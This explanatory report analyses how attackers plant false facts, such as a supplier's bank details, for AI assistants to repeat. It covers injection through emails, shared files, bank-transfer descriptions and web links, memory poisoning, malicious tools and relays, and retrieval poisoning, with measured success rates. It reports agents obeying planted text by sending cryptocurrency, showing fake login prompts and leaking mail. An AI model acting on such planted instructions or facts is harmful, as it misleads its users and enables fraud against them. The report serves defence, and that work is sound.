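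A vendor's fix may not stop every version of an attack. In a separate entry on the Copilot Studio attack, MITRE notes that Microsoft fixed the issue quickly and that the researchers' prompts no longer work, but that others might. The same could be true of Gemini, and Google's statement does not make clear whether it is.

### No success rate and no real loss

The two demonstrations are good evidence that an attacker could falsify bank details on the systems of the time, but poor evidence of how often he would succeed. Zenity has published no success rate for either attack, and it called the final version of the instructions in the earlier experiments "robust" without reporting how many times it had tried them. The researchers had also spent a long time improving those instructions, and a conference audience sees the version that worked. To estimate a rate, somebody would have to ask the question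 many times in different wordings, with and without the true record among the search results, and count how often the attacker's number came back.

The Copilot attack can look better confirmed than it is because several organisations have described it. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* explains that MITRE added the case through a partnership with Zenity. TechTarget's reporter watched Bargury's preview, and Lazzaro worked from videos and slides. None of them reports reproducing the attack independently. Zenity sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in people taking the danger seriously. However, Microsoft had strong reason to contradict the result if it was false, and did not.

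Published descriptions also differ on whether anybody was harmed. MITRE classifies the case as an "Exercise", as it does other researchers' demonstrations, and uses "Incident" for attacks by real criminals. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has an entry in its news-based monitor of AI incidents, *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot Exposed at Black Hat USA* (2024), that classifies the findings as an "AI Incident" that led to "realized harms". But the entry covers Bargury's Copilot research more broadly, and the first harm it lists is the disclosure of sensitive data. In its announcement of the partnership with MITRE, Zenity Labs writes that the victim "unknowingly transfers funds to the attacker's account", which readers could easily take as a report of a real theft.

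Lazzaro describes the attacks as proofs of concept. No money was stolen, and even the account number was a dummy. The version in MITRE's entry is one character too short for a Swiss account, and the longer version on the slides fails the standard check-digit test, so payment software would normally have rejected both. A criminal would use a working account. The more serious gap is that Zenity did not try the attack on real accounting staff, so the demonstration does not show how many of them would have paid without opening the cited file or calling the supplier.

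## Ways for false facts to reach the assistant

The email in the Copilot demonstration reached the assistant because almost anyone can email an employee. An assistant may also read shared files, database fields, web pages and its own notes, and different people can write to each of these. Other programs carry the question and the answer between the user and the model, and whoever controls one of these programs may be able to change either. A company that wants to protect its supplier details therefore needs to know who can write to every place its assistant reads, including places people don't think of as open to outsiders.

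### Messages and shared files

An attacker needs only an address to send a message, and the message can keep misleading the assistant until somebody deletes it. Editing a shared file usually requires more access but can affect more people. An attacker who can edit a file in the accounts department's folder may change the answers given to everybody whose assistant searches that folder. The attacker could be an employee or contractor, or someone who has taken over the account of one. Many file stores keep a version history that at least lets an investigator find out which account made the change.

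An outsider can also share a document from his own account. In a demonstration by Embrace The Red, the user opened a Word document that an attacker had shared and typed only a greeting to Copilot. Copilot followed the document's hidden instructions, searched the user's mail for a particular message and sent its contents to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2026. The attack stole data, but someone with that much control over Copilot could probably also have made it misstate an account number.

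### Fields that outsiders fill in

A company's database can contain text written by people outside the company. Customers describe their problems in support tickets, applicants type their names into forms, and anyone who pays the company can add a payment reference. Staff tend to think of these records as internal because they are stored in an internal system.

In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe an attack through the description field of a bank transfer. They work for the security company Blue41, which tested the assistant in the app of bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The attacker only had to send the target €0.02 with instructions for the assistant in that field, and needed no access to the target's phone or account.

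When the customer asked for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant fetched the records, including the two-cent transfer, and put them into the model's context. The model followed the text in the transfer's description and showed the customer a request to reauthenticate, as if the bank required it, which it did not. The request appeared inside the bank's app, so there was no odd sender's address to make the customer suspicious. Such a message can also mention the customer's real transactions, because they are in the model's context.

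Bunq already had filters. A crude injection set off the detector with high confidence, but the researchers wrote theirs to resemble ordinary transaction data. Vissers and Van hamme argue that a filter struggles with such text because it judges the transaction description in isolation, while the danger appears only when the assistant combines that description with the customer's question and other data.

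Blue41 discussed several remedies with bunq: giving the assistant fewer fields written by outsiders, separating data from instructions, restricting links in its answers, and watching for unusual output. Both companies then confirmed that the bank's changes stopped the attack. Like Zenity's demonstrations, this one doesn't show how often the attack would have worked.

An attacker could also target the clerk by sending the company two cents and writing in the payment reference that a supplier has changed banks. The notice would be cheap to deliver and hard to remove, since a company can't simply delete entries from its bank statement. It might stop affecting answers about recent payments as newer ones arrived. Somebody reading the statement could notice the strange description on a tiny payment, and the bank could identify the account that sent it, although a careful criminal would use somebody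 else's account.

### Web pages and ready-made prompts

Anybody can publish a web page, but an assistant will read it only if it ranks well in a search or the user opens it or asks about it. Few suppliers publish their bank details, so a clerk's assistant has little reason to look for them on the web. It might well look there for the supplier's phone number, and fraudulent numbers on web pages have already appeared in assistants' answers. A clerk who called such a number to check the bank details would reach the fraudster, who could confirm his own account as the supplier's.

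An attacker's page can stay up for years, and he may not need his own website, because many sites publish comments, reviews and replies from visitors. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) connected a trading agent to an X account and a cryptocurrency wallet. They posted a public reply asking the agent to send 0.001 ether to their address, and it did so with real currency. Marking replies as untrusted data and telling the model not to obey them stopped this simple attack.

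Some assistants also accept a prompt in a web address, so a link can open the assistant with text already filled in. The attacker only needs to show the victim the link, perhaps behind a button that offers to summarise an article. The victim has to click it and, in some products, press send. The model receives the text as the user's own message, so training it to disregard instructions in retrieved documents may not prevent the attack. The user can read the prompt on the screen, but people who expect a summary may not do so.

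A false fact delivered this way normally lasts for one conversation, so the clerk would have to ask about the supplier before it ends, which is unlikely. The link is more useful to an attacker if it makes the assistant save the false fact for later, and Microsoft has counted links on real websites that try to do this.

### The assistant's memory

Memory poisoning plants a false fact or preference in an assistant's saved notes. The attacker usually cannot write to the notes directly, so he puts his text somewhere the assistant will read it, such as an email or a document, and the assistant saves it. The note remains even if the user later deletes the email.

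Embrace The Red demonstrated this on Microsoft 365 Copilot with a document that made it save a false age and home town for the user. The only sign was a small line, "Memory updated", under the user's prompt. The same flaw allowed a document to delete memories. Microsoft reported both problems fixed in December 2025. But according to its documentation in April 2026, changes to memory still left no entries in the audit log, so an investigator would have had trouble finding out when a false memory was saved.

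#### False memories in trading agents

The trading agent that Patlan and colleagues tested runs on ElizaOS, an open framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Agents built with it managed more than $25 million in total. ElizaOS keeps one conversation history for all of an agent's users and platforms. The researchers, from Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, used this shared history to carry a false fact from one user to another.

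An attacker sent the agent a message on the chat service Discord that contained an invented record of earlier exchanges and ended with a question about flowers. The agent answered only the question but stored the whole message. When a different user asked the agent on X to transfer some ether, the agent retrieved the invented record and sent the money to the attacker's address. The transfer was on a test network, where the currency has no value.

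The instruction to distrust outside text did not prevent the attack. By the time the agent retrieved the record, it looked like part of the agent's own history, and the requested transfer seemed consistent with the agent's earlier actions.

The researchers measured the effect with a benchmark of 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks, which they ran on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Instructions planted in outside data almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but false records in memory succeeded 55.1% of the time on the most capable model tested. The researchers put these records into memory themselves, so the figure measures how often an agent acts on a false memory it already has. An attacker would also have to get the memory saved.

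Patlan and colleagues further trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on blockchain requests that included false memories, and the attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. They tested this defense only on single-step tasks, with attacks of the type the model had seen in training.

#### Planting a memory by asking questions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed how an attacker could get false records saved without direct access to an agent's memory. Their attack, MINJA, works on agents that store each question with the reasoning used to answer it and use the most similar stored examples to guide answers to new questions. The attacker is an ordinary user of the same agent as the victim.

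In one test, the agent looked up hospital records. The attacker asked about patient A and added a false claim that A's data was now under patient B. The agent repeated this claim in its reasoning, which was saved to its memory. The attacker then asked similar questions, gradually removing the claim, until the memory contained ordinary-looking questions about A paired with reasoning that led to B. When another user asked for A's prescription, the agent was likely to follow these examples and return B's.

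Dong and colleagues got 98.2% of their intended records into memory across three types of agent. When victims then asked questions, the agents produced the attacker's reasoning in 76.8% of cases on average. This rate was 57% for swapping patients in one hospital database and 90% for swapping medicines in another. The agents did about as well as before on unrelated medical and shopping questions, which would help an attacker stay unnoticed, but their scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 10 percentage points.

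Harmless questions from other users can make the attack less successful. For three pairs of patients, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of these questions rose from 25 to 100. It hardly changed in the shopping test and stayed above 80% for medicines. The researchers suggest that the search found harmless records more often for patients because the patient questions were short and similar to one another.

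MINJA also depends on users sharing a memory. Keeping separate notes for each employee would stop the attack unless the attacker could log in as the victim. The 2026 paper *When Agents Remember Too Much* criticizes earlier work for often relying on this kind of access, and studies agents that save corrupted tool results during normal work.

#### Planting a memory through a document

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, also dropped the shared memory. Their attacker controls only something the assistant reads, such as a document, email or web page, and wants it to save a false memory about the user. They measured separately whether the assistant saved the memory, whether a later search retrieved it, and whether the model then used it. The chance of success is roughly

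P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved | saved) × P(used | retrieved).

In tests of attacks on what the assistant says in conversation, such as its recommendations, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory 99.8% of the time. The memory system retrieved it for 92% of later questions on a related subject, and when it was present, the model's answer reflected it 54% of the time. Multiplied together, these give an overall rate of about 50%. Across the six models tested, the overall rate on related questions ranged from 41.0% to 73.9%. Retrieval fell to 3–8% for questions on unrelated subjects, so a false memory of this kind usually has no effect until its subject comes up.

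The attack was less reliable when the memory was meant to make an agent take an action. Overall success then ranged from 3.0% to 66.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5% of these memories. The researchers had used another model to improve their text over many attempts. A simpler attack, disguised as a user review, got GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to save a memory less than 5% of the time, though DeepSeek V4-Pro saved 79% of those in the conversation tests.

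Pulipaka and colleagues tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public chat services. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory 24 times, and Kimi saved it 22 times. The attacks were chosen because they had already worked, so these counts confirm that real products were vulnerable but overstate how often a new attack would succeed. The false memories were about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. An assistant might be less likely to save a supplier's account number from a document, or might use the number in the accounts system if it differed from the saved one.

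#### How long a false memory lasts

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in a single tool result and then gave the agent ordinary tasks in later sessions. They compared five open-source memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna. Four stored the planted text in some form nearly every time. The fifth, Mem0, stored it in 61% of runs, possibly because it extracts facts from a session and drops the rest.

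The agent carried out the attacker's aim in 8–21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. When the researchers tailored the text to each system, this rate rose to 9–46%. In longer runs with mixed tasks, the effect weakened over time in four systems. In Letta, the rate stayed at about 15% more than 30 sessions later, probably because Letta keeps some notes permanently in the context.

As with MINJA, the attack was less effective when the memory was fuller. When Yang and colleagues first stored about 50 harmless conversations in memory, the attacker's aim appeared in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none of Letta's. But in the system with the 5.3% rate, it appeared at least once in 45% of runs, which could be enough for an attacker who needs to redirect only one large payment.

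A company could reduce the risk by having its assistant save and retrieve less, but this would make the assistant somewhat less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that readily saving and retrieving notes helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. Saving more selectively would not fully solve the problem either, because *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed to survive such selection.

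### Software between the user and the model

An attacker can falsify an answer without influencing the model by using software that changes what the user sees. For example, a browser extension with permission to read and change web pages can replace an account number on the screen after the model has answered correctly. The user, or someone with access to the user's computer, has to install the extension, which can then keep changing answers until somebody removes it. The assistant's records would still contain the right number, so asking the same question on another device might expose the change.

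A tool server is a program that gives an assistant tools, such as a search of the accounts system. Outside developers write many of these tools. *MalTool* (2026) explains that an attacker who uploads a malicious tool needs a user to install it, the model to choose it for a task, and its code to do the harm. The attacker can influence the model's choice because assistants often select tools by their descriptions. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) reports that padding a description with keywords can greatly change which tool a model picks.

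A malicious accounts tool could return the correct details for every supplier but one. The model would repeat the false details just as it repeats the correct ones, and the tool's reply would not need to contain anything that looks like an instruction. Comparing the reply with the source record would reveal the fraud, unless the person checking used the same tool to look up the record.

#### Relays

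A relay, also called a router, passes requests from an application to one or more model providers. Developers use relays to save money or to reach many models through one connection. A company that uses Copilot doesn't need one, but a company that has built its own assistant might. The connections on either side are normally encrypted, but *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the relay itself holds the full text of the question, the answer and any tool results unencrypted. The relay's operator can read the answer and change an account number in it before passing it on.

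Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones in *Your Agent Is Mine*. One paid relay and eight free ones inserted malicious code into the replies. The researchers also found that no provider gave customers a cryptographic way to verify that a reply was unaltered.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed case of insertion in 3,332 replies from relays offering GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. But they tested only 20 relays. If about 2% of relays insert malicious code, as in the larger study, a random sample of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time. Their harmless coding requests also might not have triggered an attack aimed at particular users.

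The researchers did find that answers from nine of the 20 relays differed measurably from the official service's for at least one model. On one relay, 70% of the answers labelled Claude Opus 5 were correct, compared with 99% from the official service. The researchers had picked questions that cheaper models tend to get wrong, so the gap would probably be smaller in everyday use. A relay operator might have substituted a cheaper model or changed the settings, and the test can't show which. Either change could give users false facts that nobody chose.

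Liu and colleagues measured malicious code and stolen credentials, while Wu and colleagues screened for things like suspicious software packages, commands and web addresses. Neither study looked for altered facts, so a relay that changed one supplier's account number could have passed both tests. The results show that some operators tamper with replies, but not how many would falsify payment details.

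An honest operator may also lose control of the relay. In March 2026, attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program for routing requests to models. These versions stole credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that common checks on an agent's replies assume that the replies arrive as the provider produced them. A better-trained model would not help the clerk, because the relay changes the reply after the model produces it.

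### The routes compared

| Route | Access the attacker needs | What the victim does | How long the false fact lasts | Who could notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incoming message | The victim's address | Asks a related question | Until someone deletes the message | The recipient, if the text is visible, or a mail scanner |
| Shared file | Permission to edit a file, or a way to share one with the victim | Opens the file or asks a related question | Until someone corrects or removes the file | Colleagues who use the file, or anyone who checks its history |
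| Field filled in by outsiders | The ability to make a payment, open a ticket or complete a form | Asks about those records | As long as the assistant retrieves the record | Customers or staff who read the original record |
| Public web page | A website, or an account on a site that publishes posts | Asks a question that leads the assistant to the page | Until someone changes the page or it drops out of search results | The site's owner or the company the page imitates |
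| Link with a ready-made prompt | A way to show the victim the link | Clicks it and sometimes presses send | One conversation, or longer if the assistant saves it | The user, who can read the prompt |
| Memory | One of the routes above, or an account on an agent with shared memory | Uses the assistant normally, then asks a related question | Possibly dozens of sessions, until someone deletes the note | A user who sees the update notice or reviews the saved notes |
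| Browser extension | Control of an extension that can change web pages | Installs it, then reads an answer | Until someone removes the extension | Someone who asks the same question on another device |
| Tool server | Control of a tool connected to the assistant | Asks a question that uses the tool | Until someone disconnects the tool | Someone who compares its reply with the source record |
| Relay | Control of the relay or its software | Uses an assistant that depends on the relay | As long as the company uses the relay | Someone who compares the reply with the provider's record of it |

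## Why the model repeats the planted fact instead of the true one

A forged notice in a clerk's mailbox has no effect until someone asks the assistant a question that the notice seems to answer. The assistant's search must then select the notice from everything it could retrieve, and the model must take the account number from the notice rather than from the supplier's entry in the accounts system. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The paper describes its attack as the first of its kind, and several later attacks build on it.

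### The retrieval condition and the generation condition

Researchers call a system that answers from retrieved text a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system. As Copilot does when it searches by meaning, such a system compares the vector of a question *Q* with that of each text *T* in its database *D*, and gives the text the score

*s*(*Q*, *T*) = Sim(*f*(*Q*), *g*(*T*)),

where *f* and *g* are the programs that produce the vectors and Sim is a measure such as the cosine. The *k* texts with the highest scores go into the model's context. An attacker who wants the false answer *R* adds a set of planted texts Γ to the database. If *E*(*Q*; *D* ∪ Γ) stands for the *k* texts that the search now returns, the two conditions for a planted text *P* are

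*P* ∈ *E*(*Q*; *D* ∪ Γ) (retrieval), and

LLM(*Q*; *E*(*Q*; *D* ∪ Γ)) = *R* (generation).

Zou and colleagues could not predict which genuine texts would appear in the context alongside theirs, so they aimed for a text that would make a model answer *R* if it were the only one there.

They also tested texts that met only one condition. When they planted copies of the question itself, the search retrieved them every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time on one dataset because the copies contained no answer. When they planted false statements without tailoring them to the search, it retrieved 48% of them, and the model gave the attacker's answer 69% of the time. On another dataset, the search retrieved nearly all the untailored statements and the attack always worked. So a false statement may need no tailoring if few other texts are similar to the question.

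The main experiment used 100 questions from each dataset. The attacker planted five texts for each question, and the system retrieved five texts per question. The attacker could not read the database or try out the search or the model.

| Dataset | Texts in the database | Success on PaLM 2 | Success on GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93% |
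| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 91% | 92% |

A large database gave little protection, because a planted text competes only with the few texts closest to the question. The attacker also did not need the user's exact words. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions, the attack still worked 79–93% of the time.

These rates are high because there were five planted texts for five places, so the model usually saw only false passages. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether a model will repeat a claim that no other passage contradicts. In a separate test, Zou and colleagues fixed how many of the five passages were planted.

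| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The first row is closest to the supplier case, because five emails about one supplier's bank details would be more likely to attract attention than one. In that row, one false passage among four genuine ones still succeeded about half the time.

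### Attacks with one planted document

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argued that an attacker can rarely plant enough texts to outnumber the true ones, and designed an attack called CorruptRAG that uses only one. They also found that for most of a sample of 50 questions, fewer than three of the top five texts supported the right answer, so there were often few to outnumber. CorruptRAG's text presents the right answer as out of date, while a rival attack in *One Shot Dominance* (2025) makes the false answer look authoritative.

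*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested eight models against these attacks, a one-text version of PoisonedRAG, an attack called PIA-direct, and its own attack, which mentions the right answer and explains it away. The table gives the average success rate over three datasets for the four models the paper classes as frontier.

| What the planted passage does | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
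| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States the false answer (PoisonedRAG) | 34% | 54% | 41% | 43% |
| Cites invented experts or institutions (AuthChain, from *One Shot Dominance*) | 52% | 63% | 38% | 44% |
| Denies the right answer (DenialRAG) | 52% | 69% | 40% | 52% |
| Presents the right answer as outdated (CorruptRAG) | 46% | 84% | 79% | 52% |
| Asserts the false answer directly (PIA-direct) | 45% | 94% | 55% | 37% |

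GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-4o against every attack. GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.2 in every case, but only by about five or six points against CorruptRAG. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model can use what it learned in training to reject a claim that was never true, but can less easily tell whether something has changed since training. This is a problem for payments, because fraudsters already use the story "we have changed banks."

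The rates probably overstate how many users would receive only the false answer. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted any reply that contained it, even if the reply also gave the right answer or said that the sources disagreed. A clerk who saw two account numbers would have a reason to stop. Zou and colleagues used the same measure, but when they checked some replies by hand, the rate for GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. The drop might be larger for passages that mention both answers, as DenialRAG's do.

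### Planted instructions and planted facts

The email in Zenity's demonstration on Copilot contained both a false account number and instructions to use it, but an attacker can leave out the instructions. Zou and colleagues compared planting false statements with planting instructions to give the false answer, and the statements worked more often on all three datasets. Only HotpotQA allows a fair comparison, because the search found nearly all the texts of both kinds there. The statements worked 99% of the time and the instructions 93%. On the other two datasets, the search missed more of the instructions, which explains at least part of the difference.

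This comparison is harder to make for newer models. PIA-direct had the highest success rate on GPT-5.2, but Zhurekbay and colleagues describe it as an assertion in one place and as instruction-style injection in another. The other attacks in their table work mainly by making false claims, and their success on GPT-5.5 shows that an attacker doesn't need to give the model an order.

An injection detector also has nothing to find in a planted fact. In earlier studies cited by Zou and colleagues, detectors caught most planted instructions, with few false alarms. Zou and colleagues also tried to identify their planted texts by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of writing is according to a language model, but this failed because a language model had written the false statements in normal prose.

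Some planted texts fall between the two kinds. CorruptRAG's text calls other documents outdated, and *ToxicRAG* (2026) likewise disguises its single document as an update rather than an instruction. A detector could look for such claims, but it would also block genuine notices of new bank details, and the assistant would then give outdated account numbers.

### Which of two conflicting passages the model follows

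*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between retrieved passages from conflicts between a passage and what the model learned in training. The clerk's assistant faces the first kind, because the forged notice and the accounts entry give different account numbers.

A model is more likely to repeat a planted fact if the text containing it looks relevant to the question. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models real web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Making a page look more relevant to the question substantially raised the chance that the model would adopt its answer, while adding references or a confident tone had no effect or a slightly negative one. A short notice about a supplier's new bank details looks more relevant to the clerk's question than a row in a table of suppliers, even if the row is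 correct.

A recent date can move a passage up the search results before the model starts its answer. Some systems use a language model to re-sort these results. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in this role by adding invented publication dates to passages and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. All seven moved passages with newer dates up the list, in one case by 95 places. The effect was smaller in larger models but did not disappear. Anybody can put a recent date on a forged notice, so a system that sorts results this way should take dates from its own records of when each document arrived.

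#### Authority and repetition

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how the source of a piece of information affects whether a model favours it. They gave 13 open models two tables about the same fictional person, organisation or product that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth or a budget. Because the subjects were invented, the models could not have learned the answer in training. The models favoured details attributed to a government agency over those attributed to a newspaper, and in most cases both over those from an individual or a social media user.

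This preference would help the clerk if the assistant labelled one number "accounts system" and the other "email from outside the company". But repetition could overturn it. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice and the government's once, all 13 models preferred the repeated version. The repetition shifted their choices by an average of 30 percentage points. Attributing the two copies to different users had a similar effect, 34 points, but naming both users above a single copy had an effect of only 6 points, so the number of copies mattered more than the number of sources.

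An attacker could therefore gain by sending the notice twice. A careful employee might also help the attacker by accident, because forwarding the notice to a colleague to ask whether it is genuine puts a second copy of the false number where the assistant can find it.

Schuster and colleagues also offered the models a third option, that the question could not be answered. Most models chose it in a minority of cases, although nothing in the tables showed which answer was correct. For a payment, reporting both numbers would be much safer than choosing one. The models in this test had to pick from a list without reasoning first, so an assistant writing a full reply might report the conflict more often.

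#### Order and track record

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found that passages near the start of the context influenced a model's answer more than later ones, and that adding paraphrases of one opposing document changed the answer more often than adding different opposing documents. The experiments used contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power is renewable, so the results may not hold for facts that an assistant looks up. Zhurekbay and colleagues used factual questions and found that moving their planted passage among five positions changed its success rate by at most four points, but they tested this on only two small models.

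Differences between models may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models invented cases in which two sources disagreed, and changed one feature at a time. Changing the text order shifted one Qwen model's choices by 44 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by almost nothing.

They also told the models how often each source had been right before, then swapped the two histories. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 could all identify the source with the better record at least 98% of the time, but the swap changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33 and GPT-5.4's by 6. So a model may correctly identify the accounts system as more reliable than email and still give the number from the email. Changing when the reported events happened also had a large effect on some models, nearly 100 points for GPT-6 Sol and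 68 for GPT-5.4. Such models could therefore be sensitive to a claim that a supplier changed banks last week.

When given a trusted record that settled the question, all three models followed it at least 96% of the time. This is encouraging for a company that can show its assistant the source record and mark it as authoritative. But the experiment had no attacker, and a real attacker could make the forged notice look like a verified record.

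### Whether account numbers are especially exposed

Account numbers are plausibly easier to falsify than most facts, because nothing in the model's training contradicts the planted number and the attacker may have only one true record to outnumber.

In experiments with public facts, *ClashEval* (2024) found that when a retrieved document contained a wrong answer, GPT-4o gave up its own correct one more than 60% of the time. Models did this less often when they had more confidence in their own answer and when the wrong value was further from the truth. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found a similar effect of confidence. A Llama model followed the conflicting passage 85% of the time for the facts it was least likely to have learned well, and 54% of the time for those it was most likely to have learned well.

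Neither form of resistance protects a private account number. The model was never given the true number, so it can't have high confidence in it. It also can't reject the false number as too far from the truth, because one valid account number is as plausible as another.

One finding that seems to contradict this probably does not apply to private account numbers. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages were least persuasive about facts that change over time, and account numbers do change. But the study tested public facts, for which the training data may contain several conflicting versions, and the training data normally contains no version of a private number.

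A model that knows nothing about a subject depends on what it retrieves, but that doesn't make it favour the false number over the true one. The models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment knew nothing about the fictional subjects and still tended to follow the more official source. In Zenity's first attempt to falsify the details of Gamma Inc., Copilot gave the true number from the spreadsheet. Lack of knowledge explains the error best when the search misses the true record, because then the model has neither a memory nor a document to contradict the planted notice.

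The second point depends on the supplier. A new supplier may have only one entry in the accounts system. A supplier that has invoiced monthly for three years has 36 documents with the true number, and several of these could fill the places the notice needs. The attacker can choose a new supplier, or write a notice that explains why the invoices show a different number.

Retrieving more genuine documents may not help much against such an explanation. Zhurekbay and colleagues increased the number of retrieved passages from one to 20 but planted only one. The attack's success rate rose from 87% to 93% on the small model Mistral-7B and fell from 86% to 83% on Llama-3.1-8B. They don't report how many of the added passages contained the right answer, so some may have been irrelevant.

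A company would not want its assistant to report whichever account number appears in the most documents. When a supplier really does change banks, the first notice is correct and the 36 earlier invoices are out of date. An assistant that followed the majority would give the old number until enough new invoices had arrived. The retrieved text alone may not show whether the change is genuine, so somebody has to confirm it with the supplier.

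### An example with five passages

Suppose the clerk asks for a supplier's bank details and the search returns five passages in this order:

1. The forged notice, with the attacker's number *v′*
2. An email about a late delivery
3. A contract that gives no bank details
4. The supplier's entry in the accounts system, with the true number *v*
5. A note from a meeting about discounts

Only the first and fourth passages contain an account number. Assume that a passage in position *i* has a weight of 0.8 to the power *i* − 1, so that earlier passages count for more. Let *W* be the total weight of the passages that give *v*, and *W′* the total for those that give *v′*. Suppose the model reports the attacker's number with probability

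*P*(*v′*) = *W′* / (*W* + *W′*).

Here *W′* = 1 and *W* = 0.8³ = 0.512, so *P*(*v′*) = 1 / 1.512, or 66%. The last column of the table assumes that presenting the true number as outdated doubles the notice's weight. All these weights are invented for the illustration.

| What the search returns | Notice only states the number | Notice also calls the old number outdated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice first, accounts entry fourth | 66% | 80% |
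| Accounts entry first, notice fourth | 34% | 51% |
| Notice first, accounts entry fourth, true invoice fifth | 52% | 68% |
| Notice first and second, accounts entry fourth | 78% | 88% |
| Software passes on only the accounts entry | 0% | 0% |

A second true copy reduces the risk, but in this example it helps less than moving the accounts entry to the top. If the model ignored order, as some models nearly do, it would have a 50% chance of repeating a plain notice when there is one true copy and a 33% chance when there are two.

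Rank matters most at the cut-off, regardless of how the model treats the order of the passages it receives. If the notice ranked sixth, the model would never see it and the attack would fail. If the accounts entry ranked sixth instead, the notice would be the only source of an account number, and the model would almost certainly repeat that number.

The formula is crude, but its predictions roughly match measured results. If we ignore the order of the passages, it predicts success rates of 50%, 67%, 75% and 80% for one, two, three and four planted passages against a single true one. Zou and colleagues measured 48%, 76%, 84% and 90% on Natural Questions, though the number of true passages in their test varied.

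The rule in the last row works because the software removes the notice before the model reads anything. If the search doesn't find the accounts entry, the assistant has to say it has no answer. A developer could instead leave the other passages in the context and tell the model to use only the accounts entry. If the model followed this instruction 95% of the time and otherwise chose as before, the plain notice in first place would still succeed in about 3% of cases. The notice would succeed more often if it could pass for an entry from the accounts system.

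Even the stricter version protects only the path from the accounts system to the clerk. If an employee believed the notice and already changed the supplier's entry, the assistant will find the attacker's number there and report it.

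## Why the user accepts the answer

Once the attacker's account number is in the assistant's reply, the attack works only if the clerk believes the number and uses it. The clerk might well be suspicious of the same number in an email from a stranger, but the assistant's reply gives fewer reasons for suspicion, even if the assistant took the number from that email.

The reply comes from an application that the clerk's employer provides. MITRE ATLAS describes writing content for an assistant to retrieve (technique AML.T0066) as an abuse of the user's trust in the system. The reply also leaves out much of what might have made the clerk suspicious of the email, such as the sender's address, clumsy wording, or the banner that many companies add to outside mail.

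The user has probably had many correct answers from the same assistant, and an integrity attack does not change those other answers. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Some respondents said they checked AI answers less as they came to trust them.

The clerk also asked for the number, whereas a fraudster who emails a company about new bank details has to give a reason for writing. Many companies tell their staff to call the supplier when such a message arrives. A clerk who asks the assistant for a supplier's details may never see the message, and so may not realise that the details have changed or that the rule about calling applies.

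The answer arrives when the clerk is ready to pay, so checking it means interrupting a nearly finished job. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they skipped checking because they used AI to save time. The reply may also link to its source, and the link can reassure the clerk even if they never open it.

### How a citation can mislead

ATLAS has a separate technique, AML.T0067, for manipulating the parts of a reply that make it look trustworthy, including links, suggested next steps, details about retrieved documents, and citations. ATLAS lists three variants for citations: a wrong source, an invented source, and a correct citation of data the attacker supplied. The table applies these variants to the supplier's bank details.

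| Citation | What the clerk finds on opening it | Would the clerk catch the false number? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A genuine file that doesn't support the answer | The true number, or no number | Yes, if the clerk looks for the number in the file |
| An invented source | Usually a dead link or an unrelated page | Probably, because there is nothing to support the answer |
| A genuine link to a document the attacker wrote | The attacker's number | Probably not, unless the clerk asks who wrote the document |

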